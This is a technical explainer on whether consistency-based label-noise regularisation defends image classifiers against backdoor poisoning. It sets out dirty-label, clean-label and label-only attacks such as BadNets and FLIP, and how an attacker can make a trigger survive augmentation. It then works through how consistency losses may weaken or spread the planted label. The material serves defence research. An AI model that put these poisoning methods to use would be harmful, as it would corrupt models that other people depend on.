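# Clean accuracy and backdoor robustness when training with label-noise regularisation

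## Wrong labels, backdoors and the two measures

Label-noise regularisation is a family of techniques for training a classifier on data in which some labels are wrong. These techniques limit how closely the model fits any single label, so that a wrong label does less harm. One of them, consistency regularisation, adds a loss term that penalises the model for giving different predictions on inputs that should fall in the same class.

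Most wrong labels are accidental, but an attacker can also plant them so that the trained model gives wrong outputs whenever a chosen pattern appears in its input. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Regularisation designed for accidental label errors might also weaken a backdoor, but it might leave the backdoor intact or reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Evaluating it therefore requires measuring both accuracy on ordinary inputs and the attack's success rate.

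### Where labels come from and how they go wrong

In supervised classification, the training set consists of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, an image and its label. Training adjusts the parameters of a network $f$ to minimise the average loss between the predictions $f(x_i)$ and the labels. The usual loss, cross-entropy, grows as the probability that the network assigns to the given label falls, whether or not that label is correct.

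Labels often come from strangers. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, annotated the more than 14 million images of ImageNet (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023, *Label Poisoning is All You Need*). Other datasets take their labels from the web, such as WebVision, whose 2.4 million images came from crawls of Flickr and Google. *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise* (Englesson and Azizpour, 2021) cites an estimate that 20% of WebVision's labels are wrong. Labels can also come from another model, as in knowledge distillation, where a "student" network trains on the predictions of a "teacher".

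In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured how often paid workers mislabel images from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with ten classes. It has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square. Three workers labelled every training image. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced the error rate to 9.03%. Choosing a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one raised it to 40.21%.

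A transition matrix describes how the errors fall. Its entry $T_{ij}(x)$ is the probability that an image $x$ of true class $i$ ends up with label $j$:

$$T_{ij}(x) = P(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i,\, x)$$

- **Symmetric noise** ignores both the image and its class. Each label stays right with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise moves to one of the other $K-1$ classes at random. With ten classes and $\epsilon = 0.2$, a truck has about a 2.2% chance of becoming a frog, and the same chance of becoming a ship.
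- **Class-dependent noise**, also known as asymmetric noise, follows the true class: trucks become automobiles and rarely frogs.
- **Instance-dependent noise** follows the individual image, so that a blurred truck is at more risk than a sharp one.

According to statistical tests by Wei and colleagues, human labelling errors are instance-dependent, and people strongly tend to confuse similar classes. The workers in their study swapped trucks and automobiles roughly 25 to 30% of the time, far more often than any other pair.

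How much a robust method can help depends on the kind of label noise. In Englesson and Azizpour's CIFAR-10 results with 20% of labels wrong, plain cross-entropy reached 91.63% test accuracy under symmetric noise and 92.77% under asymmetric (class-dependent) noise. Generalised cross-entropy, which has no consistency term and gives less weight to labels to which the network assigns low probability, raised the symmetric figure to 94.24% but the asymmetric one only to 92.83%. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) calls asymmetric noise harder because the wrong labels are visually plausible, but these results suggest that it is, if anything, easier for ordinary training and that robust training barely helps against it. Labels an attacker picks deliberately are even less like symmetric noise, so good results on symmetric noise are weak evidence about backdoors.

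### Memorisation

A large network can fit a training set whose labels are entirely random. When only some of the labels are random, it tends to fit the others first. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as the network fitted the random ones.

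Intuitively, the network fits correct labels first because thousands of correctly labelled trucks share wheels and cabs, so one change to the parameters improves the fit to all of them. A truck labelled "frog" by chance has no large group of similar examples with the same label, so the network has to fit it more or less separately. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) derives the same two stages in a simple linear model. Early in training, the gradients from correctly labelled examples dominate and the model improves, even on the mislabelled examples. Later, the gradients from the wrong labels dominate and the model memorises those labels.

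Much noise-robust training exploits this gap. Many methods share the small-loss hypothesis, described in *ChronoSelect* (2025), that an example whose loss stays small is probably correctly labelled. A method can discard the high-loss examples, stop training early, or add a loss term that resists the late stage of fitting, as consistency regularisation does.

All of this assumes that the wrong labels have little in common. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020) observes that methods that rely on networks learning clean labels first often do better on random noise than on class-dependent or instance-dependent noise. A backdoor pattern stamped on many mislabelled images violates the assumption more seriously, because the wrong labels then share a simple visual feature that a network can learn very early.

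### Three ways to poison a training set

A backdoor's trigger is the pattern that activates it, and its target class is the class the attacker wants the model to output. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has changed. Attacks may change the image, the label or both.

A **dirty-label attack** changes both the image and its label. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to photographs of stop signs and relabelled them as speed-limit signs. The resulting detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a clean model, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the detector classified it as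 a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A **clean-label attack** alters images and leaves their labels correct. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019), a poisoned example is a slightly distorted picture of a bird, labelled "bird", with a faint pattern added as the trigger. When Turner and colleagues stamped the trigger on undistorted images of the target class, the attack mostly failed. Even at 25% poisoning, only one class exceeded 50% attack success. A network that can recognise the bird can usually predict the label without the trigger, but distorting the bird makes the trigger the easier clue. Such an attack contains no label noise, so a method that works purely by discounting wrong labels has none to act on.

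A **label-only attack** changes training labels but leaves the images alone. For example, it might label an ordinary photograph of a truck "deer". The trigger appears nowhere in the training set, yet the trained classifier labels a truck with the trigger as a deer. FLIP, an algorithm by Jha and colleagues, does this by selecting which labels to change so that training on them imitates training on images that carry the trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) surveys older label-flipping attacks, which involve no trigger and instead damage a classifier's ordinary predictions.

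Label-only poison is the most similar of the three to ordinary label noise, and it can affect fewer labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, study FLIP attacks that change 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels. The majority vote of three honest workers leaves about 4,500 labels wrong, so counting errors would not reveal the attack.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

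Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model $f$ classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that it sends to the target class. Write $T(x)$ for image $x$ with the trigger applied and $y_{\text{target}}$ for the target class. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (x,y) \text{ in } D \text{ with } f(x)=y}{\text{number of pairs in } D}$$

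$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of images } x \text{ in } D_{\text{trig}} \text{ with } f(T(x))=y_{\text{target}}}{\text{number of images in } D_{\text{trig}}}$$

where $D$ is the unmodified test set, each image $x$ paired with its true label $y$, and $D_{\text{trig}}$ is the set of test images that receive the trigger. Papers disagree about which images belong in $D_{\text{trig}}$. Take an invented test set of twenty images, a backdoored model, and "cat" as the target class:

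| True class | Images | Correct without trigger | Called "cat" with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Cat | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Deer | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Truck | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Clean accuracy is 18 out of 20, or 90%. The attack success rate depends on the denominator. Dey and Islam apply the trigger only to images from the source class, the one the attacker wants misclassified. If the source class is "dog", the rate is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Turner and colleagues count every image outside the target class, which gives 9 out of 15, or 60%. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), uses a formula that does not exclude the target class, which gives 14 out of 20, or 70%. On a balanced ten-class test set, that formula would give 10% for a flawless model with no backdoor, because it counts correctly classified target-class images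 as successful attacks.

Leaving out the target class does not bring the lowest attainable value to zero either, because a model trained on correct labels still mistakes some dogs for cats, with or without the trigger. Dey and Islam call this error rate the clean-label floor and measure it by training on clean labels. It is 0.1% when the attacker wants trucks classified as deer and 6.1% for dogs as cats. A defence that brings the dog-to-cat rate down to 7% has removed nearly everything that the backdoor added. At the same 7% rate for truck-to-deer, a model would misclassify 70 in every thousand trucks as deer, compared with one in a thousand for a clean model.

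The floor may change with the training method. A regulariser strong enough to make the model worse at telling dogs from cats should raise it, though this is an inference that Dey and Islam did not test. The fairest reference is therefore a model trained on clean labels at the same regularisation setting.

A model with a low attack success rate may also still misclassify the triggered dog. To measure this, *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. On datasets with many classes, it often found that defences broke the link between the trigger and the target class without restoring the correct prediction.

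### The attacker's trade-off and the defender's

Clean accuracy and backdoor robustness both change when an attacker alters more of the training set or a defender regularises more strongly. The resulting curves can look alike, but they mean different things.

The attacker's curve comes from varying the amount of poison while keeping the training method fixed. In the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, a larger share of triggered images made the backdoor more reliable and raised the error on clean digits. Label-only attacks show the same pattern. In one setting of Jha and colleagues, going from 150 to 1,500 changed labels raised attack success from 12.4% to 99.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.26% to 89.87%. Jha and colleagues write the attacker's goal as maximising attack success plus $\lambda$ times clean accuracy, so $\lambda$ is the weight the attacker places on clean accuracy.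 It is unrelated to the consistency weight, which is commonly written with the same letter. The defender sets that weight to control how much the consistency term counts relative to the fit to the given labels.

The defender's curve comes from varying the strength of the regularisation while keeping the poisoned data fixed. Arpit and colleagues plotted an early, related curve. They trained networks under several regularisers at many strengths, then plotted how well the networks fitted wholly random labels against the best validation accuracy on the real dataset. A flat curve meant that a regulariser could limit memorisation without reducing accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, came closest, especially when combined with adversarial training. This is encouraging, but the experiment had no trigger and no consistency term. The two axes also came from networks trained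 on different data, whereas a real defender needs a single network to learn the good labels while resisting the bad ones.

Wu and colleagues plot attack success on the horizontal axis and clean accuracy on the vertical. The attacker wants the top right corner and the defender the top left. As the amount of poisoned data increases, the attacker's curve moves right and usually falls. The defender's curve starts at the poisoned model's position and moves left if the regularisation works. It may also rise at first, because the same regularisation discounts accidental wrong labels.

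Suppose a defender tries five consistency weights on one poisoned dataset (the numbers are again invented):

| Consistency weight | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 95% |
| 1 | 91% | 70% |
| 5 | 90% | 30% |
| 10 | 88% | 10% |
| 20 | 84% | 12% |

One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one. Weight 5 dominates weight 0, since it has the same clean accuracy and far lower attack success. Weight 10 dominates weight 20, so nobody who cares only about these two measures has a reason to choose 0 or 20. Weights 1, 5 and 10 do not dominate each other, and the choice among them depends on how much clean accuracy matters relative to backdoor robustness. Moving from 5 to 10 lowers clean accuracy by two points and attack success by twenty.

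Some benchmarks use a formula to weigh clean accuracy against attack success. The defence effectiveness rating in BackdoorBench takes the fall in attack success, subtracts the fall in clean accuracy (counting a rise as zero), adds one and halves the result, so a defence that changes neither scores 0.5. Measured against weight 0, weight 5 scores 0.825 and weight 10 scores 0.915. A one-point fall in clean accuracy therefore cancels out a one-point fall in attack success. This is hard to defend in general, because clean accuracy affects every user, while attack success matters only if someone has planted a backdoor and uses it.

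A defender's curve also applies to only one poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues varied the rate from 0.1% to 10% and found that, with no defence, attack success mostly rose with it. After fine-tuning on a small clean set, the remaining attack success often rose and then fell again at the highest rate. Their explanation is that the model poisoned at 5% already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning barely changed it, whereas the model poisoned at 10% classified only 92% correctly and changed much more. Results from two defences tested at different poisoning rates therefore cannot establish that one dominates the other.

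## Consistency between altered copies of one image

A photograph of a truck still shows a truck after a three-pixel shift or a mirror flip. View consistency builds this fact into training through a loss term that compares the predictions for two or more altered copies ("views") of the same image. The term does not use the label, so a wrong label does not directly affect its value. Researchers first used it mainly for semi-supervised learning, where many training images have no label, and later for training with wrong labels.

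### One training step

Suppose the training set contains a photograph of a truck labelled "deer". One training step then works as follows:

1. Draw the image $x$ and its given label, written as a vector $y$ with a one for "deer" and zeros elsewhere.
2. Alter the image at random, twice, to get the copies $\tilde{x}_1$ and $\tilde{x}_2$.
3. Compute the predictions $p_1 = f(\tilde{x}_1)$ and $p_2 = f(\tilde{x}_2)$, each a list of class probabilities.
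4. Compare the predictions with the label, and with each other.
5. Add the two results and adjust the network's parameters to reduce the sum.

Most methods of this kind fit the form

$$\text{loss} = \ell(y, p_1, p_2) + \lambda\, d(p_1, p_2)$$

where $\ell$ is the label loss, $d$ measures how far apart the two predictions are, and $\lambda$ is the consistency weight. Squared distance and cross-entropy are common choices for $d$. Englesson and Azizpour instead use the Jensen-Shannon divergence for both terms. For two probability vectors $p$ and $q$ and a number $\pi$ between 0 and 1, it is

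$$\mathrm{JS}_\pi(p,q) = \pi\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \pi p + (1-\pi) q$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_k p_k \log (p_k/m_k)$ sums over the classes. The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal. Unlike cross-entropy it has an upper limit, so one badly fitting label can add only so much to the loss. Their loss for two copies is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{Z}\left[\mathrm{JS}_\pi\!\left(y, \tfrac{p_1+p_2}{2}\right) + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{JS}_{1/2}(p_1,p_2)\right], \qquad Z = -(1-\pi)\log(1-\pi)$$

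The first term pulls the average prediction towards the label and the second pulls the two predictions together. $Z$ only rescales the loss, which would otherwise become tiny as $\pi$ approached 0 or 1.

Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, derive both terms from a single quantity that allows any number of copies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GJS}} = \frac{1}{Z}\left[H\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\, p^{(i)}\right) - \sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\, H\!\left(p^{(i)}\right)\right]$$

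Here $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ is the entropy, $p^{(1)}$ is the label vector, and $p^{(2)}$ to $p^{(M)}$ are the predictions for $M-1$ copies. The label has weight $\pi_1 = \pi$, and the predictions share the remaining $1-\pi$ equally. With $M=3$ this is the two-copy loss.

The generalised loss has no separate consistency weight, so raising $\pi$ both makes the label term more tolerant of wrong labels and weakens the consistency term. The label term approaches cross-entropy as $\pi$ approaches 0, and half the mean absolute error as $\pi$ approaches 1. Cross-entropy trains quickly but fits wrong labels, while mean absolute error tolerates them but trains slowly. Dividing by $Z$ gives the consistency term a coefficient of $1/(-\log(1-\pi))$, which is about 9.5 at $\pi = 0.1$, 1.4 at $\pi = 0.5$ and 0.43 at $\pi = 0.9$.

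### Unstable predictions around wrong labels

Two observations motivated the method. Englesson and Azizpour trained networks with cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, and measured consistency as how often a network predicted the same class for a training image and an altered copy of it. Consistency was lower with noisy labels, falling from 86.2% when all labels were correct to 71.3% with 20% symmetric noise and 46.7% with 60%. It also fell as a network began to fit the wrong labels, most of all on the mislabelled images.

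This correlation makes sense if a network memorises a mislabelled truck through small details of that one picture, which a crop or colour change can destroy. But it does not establish that enforcing consistency helps. Removing only the consistency term is a better test. At 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, the Jensen-Shannon label loss alone reached 71.0% validation accuracy. Averaging the predictions for two copies lowered that to 68.7%, and adding the consistency term raised it to 74.3%. The gain therefore came from the consistency term and not from the extra copy.

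The evidence is weaker that the term mainly helps around mislabelled images. At $\pi = 0.5$, applying it only to mislabelled images gave 74.1%, compared with 72.9% for applying it only to correctly labelled ones. The order reverses at $\pi = 0.1$ (71.0% against 72.6%) and at $\pi = 0.9$ (68.0% against 70.2%).

### Accuracy gains on noisy labels

The results of Englesson and Azizpour allow a comparison of cross-entropy, the Jensen-Shannon label loss on one copy, and the generalised loss with its consistency term. All figures are test accuracies in per cent, except that the WebVision row uses the validation set of a 50-class version:

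| Dataset and label noise | Cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon, no consistency | Generalised, with consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 95.77 | 95.89 | 95.91 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 91.63 | 94.52 | 95.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 81.99 | 89.64 | 91.64 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 87.12 | 87.99 | 89.65 |
| CIFAR-100, none | 77.60 | 77.95 | 79.27 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 65.74 | 75.41 | 78.05 |
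| CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric | 44.42 | 64.36 | 70.15 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 10.74 | 45.05 | 44.49 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 49.45 | 49.36 | 63.70 |
| WebVision, about 20% | 70.69 | 74.56 | 77.99 |

Much of the improvement on symmetric noise comes from the label loss. On CIFAR-10 at 20% noise, it accounts for 2.9 of the 3.7 points gained over cross-entropy. But on CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, the label loss alone gains nothing, while the version with consistency gains 14 points. This second result is the most relevant to planted labels, because the wrong labels in asymmetric noise also follow a pattern.

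Unfortunately, the result is also fragile. Englesson and Azizpour tuned $\pi$ for each noise rate on a clean validation set. When they instead tuned it once, at 40% symmetric noise on a noisy validation set, and gave all methods the same learning rate and weight decay, the 63.70% fell to 52.34%. Augmentation strength mattered just as much. Their full recipe combined random crops and mirror flips with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image operations, and Cutout, which blanks a 16-pixel-wide square. With only crops and flips, validation accuracy in the same noise setting dropped from 62.6% to 44.9%, barely above the 42.9% of generalised cross-entropy with the same weak augmentation.

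The gains on naturally noisy data are easier to trust. On WebVision, one network trained with the generalised loss scored 77.99%, slightly above the 77.32% of DivideMix, which trains two larger networks and treats suspect labels separately. The loss also beat cross-entropy on two other web-collected datasets, by 4.8 points on ANIMAL-10N (an estimated 8% of labels wrong) and by 4.9 points on Food-101N (an estimated 20%). Training on all three datasets used weak augmentation.

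Going from one copy to two improved accuracy at every noise rate on CIFAR-100, but adding more copies lowered it at 60% noise. Englesson and Azizpour suspect that extra copies make the consistency term too important when few labels are correct. A network can satisfy that term trivially by predicting nearly equal probabilities for every class. They prove robustness to label noise only in the limit where $\pi$ approaches 1 and the consistency term disappears, so the evidence for the term itself is purely experimental.

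### View consistency in 2026

These results are five years old, and recent methods use view consistency as one part of a larger system. In *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) first sort the training images, counting an image as clean if the model's predictions for it or its nearest neighbours match the given labels closely enough. If two views of an image produce very different predictions, the method treats the image as belonging to none of the known classes. It then applies view consistency only to clean images and mislabelled images from known classes, together with consistency between neighbouring images and between features.

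This sorting could help or hurt the defence against a trigger, though that is an inference from the design. A poisoned truck image might fall into the "none of the known classes" group if one altered copy kept the trigger and the other lost it. But once the network has learned the backdoor, a truck image with its trigger intact fits its "deer" label and looks clean.

*Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) compares weakly and strongly altered views of an image. At this stage, it ignores the given labels and groups images by the network's confident predictions. *Leveraging Dissimilarity Invariance as a Robust Anchor for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) also uses weak and strong augmentation, as an add-on to an existing noisy-label method. Its benchmarks include WebVision, human-labelled versions of both CIFAR datasets, and tests with symmetric, asymmetric and instance-dependent noise.

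Augmentation is not a neutral ingredient in such systems. According to *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (2026), it biases the training data in a way that affects both optimisation and the gap between learning from noisy and clean labels. (The paper's term "learning consistency" refers to that gap and has nothing to do with agreement between views.)

### How a crop changes a trigger

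There is little direct evidence on view consistency and backdoor triggers, and the closest measurements are of other regularisers. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) tested four, including a contrastive loss and manifold mixup, and found that regularisation usually lowered attack success but sometimes had no effect or raised it slightly. The effect of view consistency depends largely on whether the alterations remove the trigger.

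Suppose a 32×32 image has a 3×3 trigger flush in its bottom right corner. The crop that Englesson and Azizpour used in their CIFAR training pads the image with 4 pixels on every side, then cuts a random 32×32 window out of the resulting 40×40 square. The window can start at any of nine rows and nine columns (0 to 8), which makes 81 possible crops.

The trigger fills rows 33 to 35 of the padded image, counting from 0, and a window starting at row $r$ covers rows $r$ to $r+31$. All three trigger rows survive if $r$ is at least 4, which allows five starting rows. None survives if $r$ is 0 or 1. The same holds for columns, so:

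- The trigger survives whole in $5 \times 5 = 25$ of 81 crops (31%).
- It vanishes in $81 - 7 \times 7 = 32$ crops (40%).
- Part of it survives in the other 24 (30%).

With two independent crops, both copies keep at least part of the trigger in 37% of pairs, and both lose it entirely in 16%. In the remaining 48%, only one copy keeps any of it.

A pattern spread over the whole image survives every crop, since each crop keeps at least 28×28 of the original 32×32 pixels. A trigger repeated in all four corners also survives, because every crop contains at least one whole copy.

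Turner and colleagues tested their clean-label attack with ordinary augmentation and no consistency term. Random flips and 2-pixel crops made a one-corner trigger essentially ineffective but increased the success of a four-corner trigger. They conjecture that altered images are harder to classify, so the network relies more on a trigger that survives every alteration. A consistency term also makes the training task harder and could plausibly have the same side effect.

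Augmentation can also make a surviving trigger more reliable. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images with a 3×3 trigger in one fixed position. Moving the trigger by two or three pixels at test time cut attack success from 100% to below 50%, and flipping the test image cut it to about 1%. They then describe how an attacker can make the backdoor survive such changes by randomly transforming the poisoned images before training. A defender who trains on random crops does much the same to every poisoned image whose trigger survives the crop.

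When a backdoor trigger still works in altered copies of an image, the model's predictions are wrong but stable, so the consistency term may have almost nothing to correct. In *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), most triggered images kept their predicted class under deliberately chosen perturbations, whether the trigger was a patch or a pattern blended into the whole image. Englesson and Azizpour found the opposite for accidental label errors, where wrong labels were associated with unstable predictions.

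### Weakening the backdoor or spreading the wrong label

When one crop keeps the trigger and the other loses it, the consistency term directly measures how much the trigger changes the prediction.

Suppose the poisoned truck image is labelled "deer", and the network predicts "deer" for the copy with the trigger and "truck" for the copy without it. Making the predictions agree weakens the link between the trigger and the target class if both move to "truck", but spreads the wrong label to the copy without the trigger if both move to "deer".

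The generalised Jensen-Shannon loss can be worked out for each outcome. In this invented example, every prediction gives 90% to one class and 10% to the other:

| Predictions for the two copies | $\pi = 0.1$ | $\pi = 0.5$ | $\pi = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "deer" | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One "deer", one "truck" | 4.17 | 1.15 | 0.72 |
| Both "truck" | 2.04 | 1.52 | 1.17 |

For this image alone, the loss is always lowest when the model predicts the attacker's label for every copy. The consistency term is zero in both the first and last rows, so it does not favour the correct class. Any training signal towards "truck" must come from other images.

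There are usually plenty of correctly labelled images of the same class. If an attacker poisons 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, spread evenly over the nine classes other than "deer", about 56 trucks are wrongly labelled "deer". With two crops per image, one pass through the data contains about 44 trigger-free copies of those trucks and nearly 9,900 copies of correctly labelled ones. To predict "deer" for the 44, the network would have to memorise them individually, which tends to happen late in training. If all 500 poisoned images are trucks, there are 395 trigger-free copies with the wrong label and 9,000 correctly labelled copies, so the wrong label spreads more easily.

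Now suppose the correctly labelled trucks keep the prediction for the trigger-free copy at "truck". That leaves the middle row (a working backdoor) and the bottom row (no backdoor). The working backdoor has a higher loss at $\pi = 0.1$ and a lower loss at 0.5 and 0.9. The order is the same when the loss is averaged over all pairs of crops, with a partial trigger treated as a whole one. At $\pi = 0.1$, a backdoored network has an average loss of 2.35 on the poisoned image, compared with 2.04 for a network unaffected by the trigger. At $\pi = 0.5$, the average losses are 0.83 and 1.52 respectively.

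If the trigger covers the whole image, both copies always carry it. The comparison is then between the first and last rows, and the backdoor incurs a smaller penalty at every setting.

This arithmetic covers the loss on one image and cannot predict a full training run, but it suggests that a setting chosen for accidental label noise could be wrong for a backdoor. The theory of noise robustness favours $\pi$ near 1, where the consistency term is weakest. In practice, the best values that Englesson and Azizpour found on CIFAR-10 were 0.3, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for symmetric noise of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. These values vary widely, so they give a defender little guidance.

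Some of the protection may also come from the choice of label loss. Suppose the network gives a trigger-free truck only a 1% chance of being a deer. Under the gradient formulas of Englesson and Azizpour, a "deer" label multiplies the gradient of that probability by 100 with cross-entropy, but by only 6.7 with the Jensen-Shannon label loss at $\pi = 0.5$. The smaller factor should make it easier for the correctly labelled trucks to outweigh the "deer" label.

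The direction of the correction also matters. Englesson and Azizpour let the consistency term change both predictions. Other implementations could hold one prediction fixed and train the other to match it. If the fixed prediction comes from a lightly altered copy, the trigger is more likely to be intact there, and the term would train the model to predict the attacker's label for the more heavily altered copy.

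In a clean-label attack, a poisoned image labelled "bird" does show a bird. Giving the same label to a copy without the trigger teaches the network to recognise the distorted bird without relying on the trigger, which should weaken the backdoor. In a label-only attack, the training images contain no trigger to crop out, so view consistency can act only on the wrong labels.

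## Consistency between neighbouring images

View consistency does little to correct a network that predicts the same wrong class for every altered copy of an image. Neighbour consistency uses the network's predictions for other, similar images. If a photograph of a truck carries the label "deer", but the network predicts "truck" for the images most similar to it, the label is probably wrong.

*Learning With Neighbor Consistency for Noisy Labels* (Iscen, 2022) turns this idea into a loss term called Neighbor Consistency Regularization. The term is based on label propagation, an older technique that links all the images of a dataset in a graph by similarity, then finds predictions that stay close to the given labels and differ little between linked images. Label propagation needs precomputed features and a new graph for every new test image. Neighbor Consistency Regularization applies the same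 two criteria during ordinary training, which produces a normal network that can classify new images without a graph.

### How the loss term works

A classification network first turns an image into a feature vector, then turns that vector into one score per class, usually with a single linear layer. The method assumes that the network memorises wrong labels less severely in its features than in its final layer. A truck labelled "deer" should then still lie close to other trucks in feature space, even if the final layer has begun to classify it as a deer.

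For a batch of $m$ images, the loss term works as follows:

1. Compute the feature vector $v_i$ and the class scores $z_i$ of every image.
2. Compute the cosine similarity $s_{ij} = v_i \cdot v_j / (\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|)$ of every pair. It lies between 0 and 1 when the features contain no negative numbers. Set $s_{ii}$ to 0, so that no image counts as its own neighbour.
3. For each image, find the $k$ images in the batch with the highest similarity.
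4. Average the predictions for those $k$ neighbours, giving more weight to the more similar ones.
5. Penalise the difference between the image's own prediction and this average.

In symbols,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCR}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\sigma(z_i/T)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{j\in \mathrm{NN}_k(v_i)} \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_{l} s_{il}}\;\sigma(z_j/T)\right)$$

where $\mathrm{NN}_k(v_i)$ is the set of $k$ nearest neighbours, $l$ runs over the same set, and $\sigma$ (the softmax function) turns scores into probabilities.

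The divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters. With the image's own prediction first, the penalty is large when that prediction favours a class that has almost no probability in the neighbours' average. The penalty is mild when the neighbours are split between two classes and the image's prediction is concentrated on one of them.

The temperature $T$ softens all predictions before the comparison. At the published value of 2, a two-class prediction of 90% and 10% becomes 75% and 25%. At a very high temperature, every prediction would be nearly uniform, and the method would turn into label smoothing, which mixes each label with equal probabilities for all classes.

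The full loss combines this term with the ordinary label loss $\mathcal{L}_S$:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_S + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCR}}$$

The consistency weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Raising it also lowers the weight of the label loss, so at $\alpha = 0.9$ the neighbour term has nine times the weight of that loss. This corresponds to $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha) = 9$ in the notation used for view consistency.

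The gradient changes the predictions for both the image and its neighbours, and also the features that determine which images are its neighbours. Correctly labelled trucks therefore pull the mislabelled truck's prediction towards "truck", while it pulls their predictions slightly towards "deer".

At the start of training the features are close to random, and so are the neighbours. The method can therefore begin with a warm-up of $e$ epochs (passes through the training data) in which $\alpha$ is 0 and the network trains on the labels alone.

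### Settings that worked

Iscen varied the settings one at a time on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise. At every noise rate above zero, $\alpha = 0.9$ gave the best validation accuracy, and a small neighbourhood such as $k = 10$ beat a large one. At high noise rates, skipping the warm-up worked best because the network memorised wrong labels during it. With no noise or 20% noise, accuracy changed little across the settings.

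The weight of the neighbour term and the length of the warm-up differed considerably between datasets in the final experiments, so a defender can't simply copy a published value. The weight was 0.1 on both CIFAR datasets, 0.5 on WebVision, and 0.7 or 0.9 on mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On the CIFAR datasets, the neighbour term was added to early-learning regularisation, a separate method against memorisation. The warm-up took 50 of 250 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 200 of 250 on CIFAR-100.

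Batch size is effectively another hyperparameter, because the neighbours come from the same batch. On the full WebVision dataset, with 1,000 classes, accuracy rose from 73.9% with 256 images per batch to 75.7% with 1,024, then levelled off. The smaller batches probably did worse because most images had no neighbour of their own class. A batch of 256 contains on average only a quarter of an image per class on WebVision, compared with about 25 images per class on CIFAR-10.

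### Accuracy on noisy labels

The main comparison used two versions of mini-ImageNet. In the "Blue" version, the wrong labels are symmetric noise. In the "Red" version, wrong results from an image search replace some of the images, so the errors are more realistic and the mislabelled images often share visual features with their labelled class. The table gives validation accuracy in per cent. The last column shows ordinary training after removing every mislabelled image, which is possible only because the experimenter knows which labels are wrong.

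| Dataset and noise rate | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Neighbour consistency | Wrong labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, 0% | 65.8 | 67.5 | 66.5 | 65.8 |
| Blue, 20% | 49.5 | 60.2 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| Blue, 40% | 36.6 | 50.2 | 54.1 | 60.6 |
| Blue, 80% | 13.1 | 20.9 | 20.7 | 45.4 |
| Red, 0% | 63.5 | 65.7 | 64.0 | 63.5 |
| Red, 20% | 55.3 | 59.7 | 60.9 | 61.7 |
| Red, 40% | 49.5 | 54.0 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
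| Red, 80% | 36.4 | 39.7 | 40.9 | 41.5 |

The largest gain over ordinary training is 17.5 points, on Blue at 40% noise. But label smoothing, which ignores neighbouring images, provides 13.6 of those points.

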